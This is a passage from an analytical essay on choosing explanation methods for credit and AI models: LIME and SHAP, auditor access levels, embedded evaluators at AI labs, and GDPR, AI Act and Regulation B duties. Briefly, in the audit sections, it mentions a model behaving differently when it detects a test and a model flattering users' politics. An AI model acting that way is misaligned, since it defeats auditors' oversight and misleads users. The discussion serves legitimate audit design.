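One argument for model-agnostic methods is that they leave people free to choose an accurate model, while a transparent model must be simple enough for a person to understand. Judging whether a sentence is positive, for example, involves too large a vocabulary for a short set of rules, and negation makes the task harder. This is a good reason not to insist on transparent models for text, but it isn't a reason to reject model-oriented methods, since a lender can choose boosted trees for their accuracy and explain them with TreeSHAP.

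**Freedom of explanation.** An engineer looking for faults may want the evidence against a prediction, while an applicant may want a counterfactual. People also differ in how much detail they can handle. Ribeiro and colleagues cite one case in which users found 41 rules overwhelming and another in which a user patiently analysed 29,050. A separate explanation procedure can adapt to each reader without changing the model. But this also works for readable models. Any method that needs only queries can be applied to the loan formula, so its owner can have both the formula and the extra explanations.

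Model-agnostic methods can explain a prediction using a different representation from the model's. LIME, for example, can explain it in terms of words, whatever numbers the network uses to represent them. Integrated gradients can do this too, by adding up the attributions of the numbers that represent each word. Querying the model has a clearer advantage when the reader asks about a property spread across the input, such as the regularity of salary payments in a bank statement, because the lender can edit the payments and run the model again.

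**Easier switching between models.** A firm that relies on one kind of readable model can use only that model's kind of explanation, and has to retrain its staff if it changes models. Model-oriented methods have the same problem. When the lender replaced TreeSHAP with integrated gradients, the contribution of a stable income seemed to rise. If the lender had used KernelSHAP with one baseline throughout, two models with the same scores would have shown the same contribution. This is an advantage, but the lender could also have avoided the confusion by using matching baselines for its two model-oriented methods.

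Comparing models of different types requires a model-agnostic strategy. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain how two classifiers, a logistic regression on single words and a neural network on sentence embeddings, rated the sentence "This is not bad." Both explanations were weights for the same four words, so a reader could compare them directly, which would not have been possible with the regression's own weights and the network's internal values.

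This last argument comes closest to showing that a model-agnostic strategy is necessary, but scores in a fair comparison must be defined the same way and can be computed differently. Interventional Shapley values mean the same thing whether TreeSHAP computes them exactly for a tree or KernelSHAP estimates them for a network, provided both use the same comparison records. The lender therefore needs a query-based method only for the network.

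Ribeiro and colleagues, the inventors of LIME, also name exceptions to their own advice. If the law or ethics require an exact explanation, a black box may be unacceptable or even illegal. They also accept readable models where readability matters much more than accuracy, or where a readable model with a few well-chosen features is just as accurate. They concede that people can correct a readable model more easily, as the doctors could with the asthma curve. Loan decisions often fall under at least one of these exceptions, so Ribeiro and colleagues are closer to Rudin on the lender's problem than their general position suggests.

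### Secrecy as a business choice

Rudin also challenges the condition that the model's internals are inaccessible. Keeping a formula secret is a business decision that policy can change. Secrecy is profitable because a three-rule list that anyone can copy is hard to sell, even if it predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS does.

Rudin suggests two possible mandates. One would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. The other, milder mandate would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same problem. This would at least give buyers a reason to ask what they gain by paying for the black box.

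Companies often reply that people would game a published formula. Rudin answers that a formula people can game is probably badly designed. If low debt really makes repayment more likely, an applicant who pays off a debt to raise the score has become a better risk. This answer doesn't work for a feature like x3, which is only correlated with repayment in the records, because an applicant might be able to change x3 without becoming more likely to repay. But that is also a reason not to use x3.

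Rudin's objection is strongest for scores computed from tabular data, where readable alternatives often exist. Publishing a language model's weights would not make the model readable, and Casper and colleagues accept that people could misuse leaked models. In either case, the objection is aimed at legislators and companies, and an auditor whose report is due next month still has to work with whatever access the company grants.

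### What each level of access allows

That access need not be all or nothing. Casper and colleagues distinguish several levels. The table matches them with explanation methods.

| Level | What the auditor gets | Examples of what becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | LIME, KernelSHAP, anchors, counterfactuals |
| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as the probabilities of words | ContextCite, which needs the probability of a fixed reply |
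| De facto white-box | Any computation on the model, without being able to copy its weights | Gradients, probes, patching, further training |
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights | The same methods, plus copying the model |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, results of internal tests | Tracing a fault to the data; choosing better tests |

The most important step for explanation is from grey-box to de facto white-box access, which lets an auditor use every model-oriented method while the weights stay on the company's servers. Casper and colleagues describe one arrangement in which auditors develop tests on a mock model they can access fully, then submit the tests to be run on the real one. Auditors can also work on site, as more than 300 International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Financial auditors already handle confidential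 records under contracts that penalise leaks.

None of these arrangements is perfectly safe, because some internal values can reveal the weights. For instance, an auditor may be able to reconstruct the weights if an interface returns each one multiplied by the activation it acts on. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process in which a company can object to a particular request and someone else decides.

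Outside-the-box access can make queries far more useful, although it does not show what a model computes. With the lender's records, for example, the auditor would see that x1 and x3 always agree and would know to submit an applicant for whom they differ.

Casper and colleagues argue that queries can reveal a fault but can never show that a model has none. Their example is a language model that might tell conservative and liberal users what they want to hear. An auditor with query access can try many conversations and find no such behaviour. An auditor with white-box access can also train a probe to detect the user's politics from the model's activations. If the probe fails, this is better evidence than the conversations alone that the model does not adjust its answers, but it is not proof, because a simple probe can miss information the model stores in a more complicated form.

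In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur recommend query access, but only as a minimum. They compare it with access to the training data, the training procedure, and the model's "skeleton" (its structure without its weights). Any one of these is compatible with many different finished models, which queries can distinguish.

Query access also exposes few trade secrets and allows tests of situations that have not arisen yet, and the same test still works after the developer changes the architecture. But it cannot show what the developers intended or whether they were careful. Cen and Alur mention that around 2017 Facebook began giving emoji reactions five times the weight of likes when ranking posts. This spread emotional content, and the public learned of the change from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the training objective might have questioned the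 choice much earlier.

The results of a query audit are guaranteed to reflect how a system would behave in practice only if the company lets the auditor query the same system that it uses, and if the system responds to auditors as it does to everyone else. Cen and Alur go too far when they write that the results are guaranteed to be faithful without these conditions. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs for them. A model can also behave differently when it detects a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this problem among the limits of testing only finished models.

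How much access an auditor needs beyond queries depends partly on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test in which the starting assumption acts as a legal presumption. Suppose an auditor may submit only 50 applications and the results are inconclusive. The lender passes if the law presumes that its score is fair, but if the lender has to prove fairness, it fails and so has a strong reason to offer the auditor more access.

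### Evaluators inside AI companies

Some AI companies now let selected outsiders see more than outputs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Anthropic says it is doing this because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as the company does.

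The six team members have company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, as Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this and did so.

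A committee of the UK Parliament then asked for the full report. Anthropic refused on 4 December. In the letter *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee's chair asked again the same day. In a reply with the same title, Byrne (2026) argued that material kept from the public could still be shown to a committee in confidence.

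METR could check the evidence in the dispute, but everyone else has to trust METR or gather their own evidence from outside. An explanation based on secret weights could have the same problem, although the dispute was not about explaining a model's outputs.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw written reasoning and ask for more access, which OpenAI can refuse. They cannot publish results about internal-only models, but an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce writes that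 this is not comparable to employee-like access.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of a September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic. The assessors have some protection against silent restrictions. Six people from Apollo Research will work at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal.

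The four assessors do not all use the same strategy. Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, so its work is model-oriented even though the models are closed to the public. METR's planned access, as Mowshowitz quotes it, consists of sampling outputs from versions saved during training and reading records of the training run, which amounts to query access plus outside-the-box information. Depending on what the agreement covers, an evaluator working inside the company may therefore still need model-agnostic methods.

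### What the law requires

Legal duties to explain mostly fall on the companies that make decisions or supply scores. The law affects the choice of strategy because it determines what explanation is sufficient and can give a court or authority access that the public lacks.

#### The GDPR and trade secrets

In the leading European case, a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet (*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, 2025). CK's credit score was good, so she wanted to know what had happened. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

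In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough, because the customer could not understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

That suggestion describes a counterfactual, such as "you would have been approved with low debt", and queries can provide one.

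The words "actually applied" rule out weaker explanations, such as the x3 rule. Rudin complained in 2018 that the GDPR left unclear whether an explanation must be accurate, and the judgment partly answers that complaint.

Trade secrets do not cancel the right to an explanation. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal one, it has to give the disputed information to the court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests in the individual case. The court may therefore have access to a scoring formula that the customer cannot see. An expert working for the court could read that formula and would not need a surrogate model. In *CJEU confirms “right of explanation”*, the law firm Stibbe expects the ruling to have a significant impact on organisations that use AI to make automated decisions about individuals.

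These rules may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR on automated decisions and on a company's grounds for refusing requests for information.

#### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, gives people a separate right to ask for an explanation when someone used a high-risk AI system to reach a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Credit decisions can qualify because, as the leasing industry's association Leaseurope notes, systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

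The right's start date is not entirely clear. A 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, moved the obligations for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on that reading the right has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. However, the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A company could therefore argue that no credit model legally counts as high-risk until 2 December 2027, so an applicant cannot be sure of winning a claim before then.

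Article 86 places the duty to explain on the organisation that uses the system, which may not be the one that built it. A bank that buys a score from a closed model knows what role the score played in its decision, because it wrote its own procedure. To explain why the score was low, it needs either reasons from the vendor or results from its own queries to the model. The legal duty can therefore make a model-agnostic strategy necessary, unless the bank negotiates better access when it buys the score.

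#### US adverse-action notices

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle refused applicants to the specific principal reasons. "You did not reach the required score" is not specific enough. The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored.

The official commentary on Regulation B accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. One is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Another is to compare the applicant with the average applicant instead. Both are attributions, but they use different baselines. In the loan model, only applicants with a stable income and low debt pass. Compared with them, the refused applicant with a stable income and high debt loses 0.4 for debt and nothing for income. With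 the average applicant as the baseline, the refused applicant's interventional Shapley values are +0.1875 for income and −0.1625 for debt. The lender should name debt as the reason under both methods.

For more complicated models, different baselines can produce different reasons, and the commentary lets the lender choose the baseline. A lender could therefore pick the one that produces the most convenient reasons. But it cannot use a surrogate that names x3, because the model never scored x3.

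Queries can satisfy this requirement if they go to the real model and change the real features, but they are rarely the only way. A lender with its own additive model can read the reasons from the model's graphs, and one with boosted trees can use TreeSHAP. As in Europe, queries become necessary when the lender uses someone else's closed model and the vendor supplies no usable reasons.

### From a situation to a strategy

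The two conditions can be turned into a short series of questions about the person or organisation that needs the explanation.

1. Can they choose the model, and is a readable one accurate enough? If yes, they should build the readable model. If no, go to question 2.
2. Can they examine the model's internals? If yes, go to question 3. If no, go to question 5.
3. Can they follow the model's own computation? If yes, they should read it, since it is already the explanation. If no, go to question 4.
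4. Does a tested method for this kind of model answer what they want to know? If yes, they should use a model-oriented method. If no, go to question 5.
5. Can they run the model on inputs of their choice? If yes, they need a model-agnostic method. If no, they can fit a surrogate to past outputs, but only to get hypotheses, and should ask for more access.

An outside auditor of a proprietary credit score cannot choose the model or see inside it, so the answers to questions 1 and 2 are no. If the company accepts test applications, the answer to question 5 is yes, and the auditor needs a model-agnostic method. If the company releases only past scores, the auditor has to work from those, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. If a court later orders the company to show the auditor the formula, the answer to question 2 becomes yes. If that formula is a short weighted sum, the answer to question 3 is also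 yes, and the auditor can read it directly.

For the firm with the loan assistant, the answers to these questions change over time. Before launch, it can choose the model, but no readable language model is good enough, so the answer to question 1 is no. If it picks an open model, it can examine the internals but not follow the whole computation. It then reaches question 4, where a method such as AttnLRP may be able to show which sentences of a letter led to a refusal. The firm might still prefer a model-agnostic method such as ContextCite, but its reason would be convenience.

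If the firm picks a closed model and a customer later disputes a reply, the answers to questions 1 and 2 are both no. The firm has to query the same version of the model with the original prompt. If the provider has withdrawn that version, the firm can query only its successor, and the results will be evidence about a different model.
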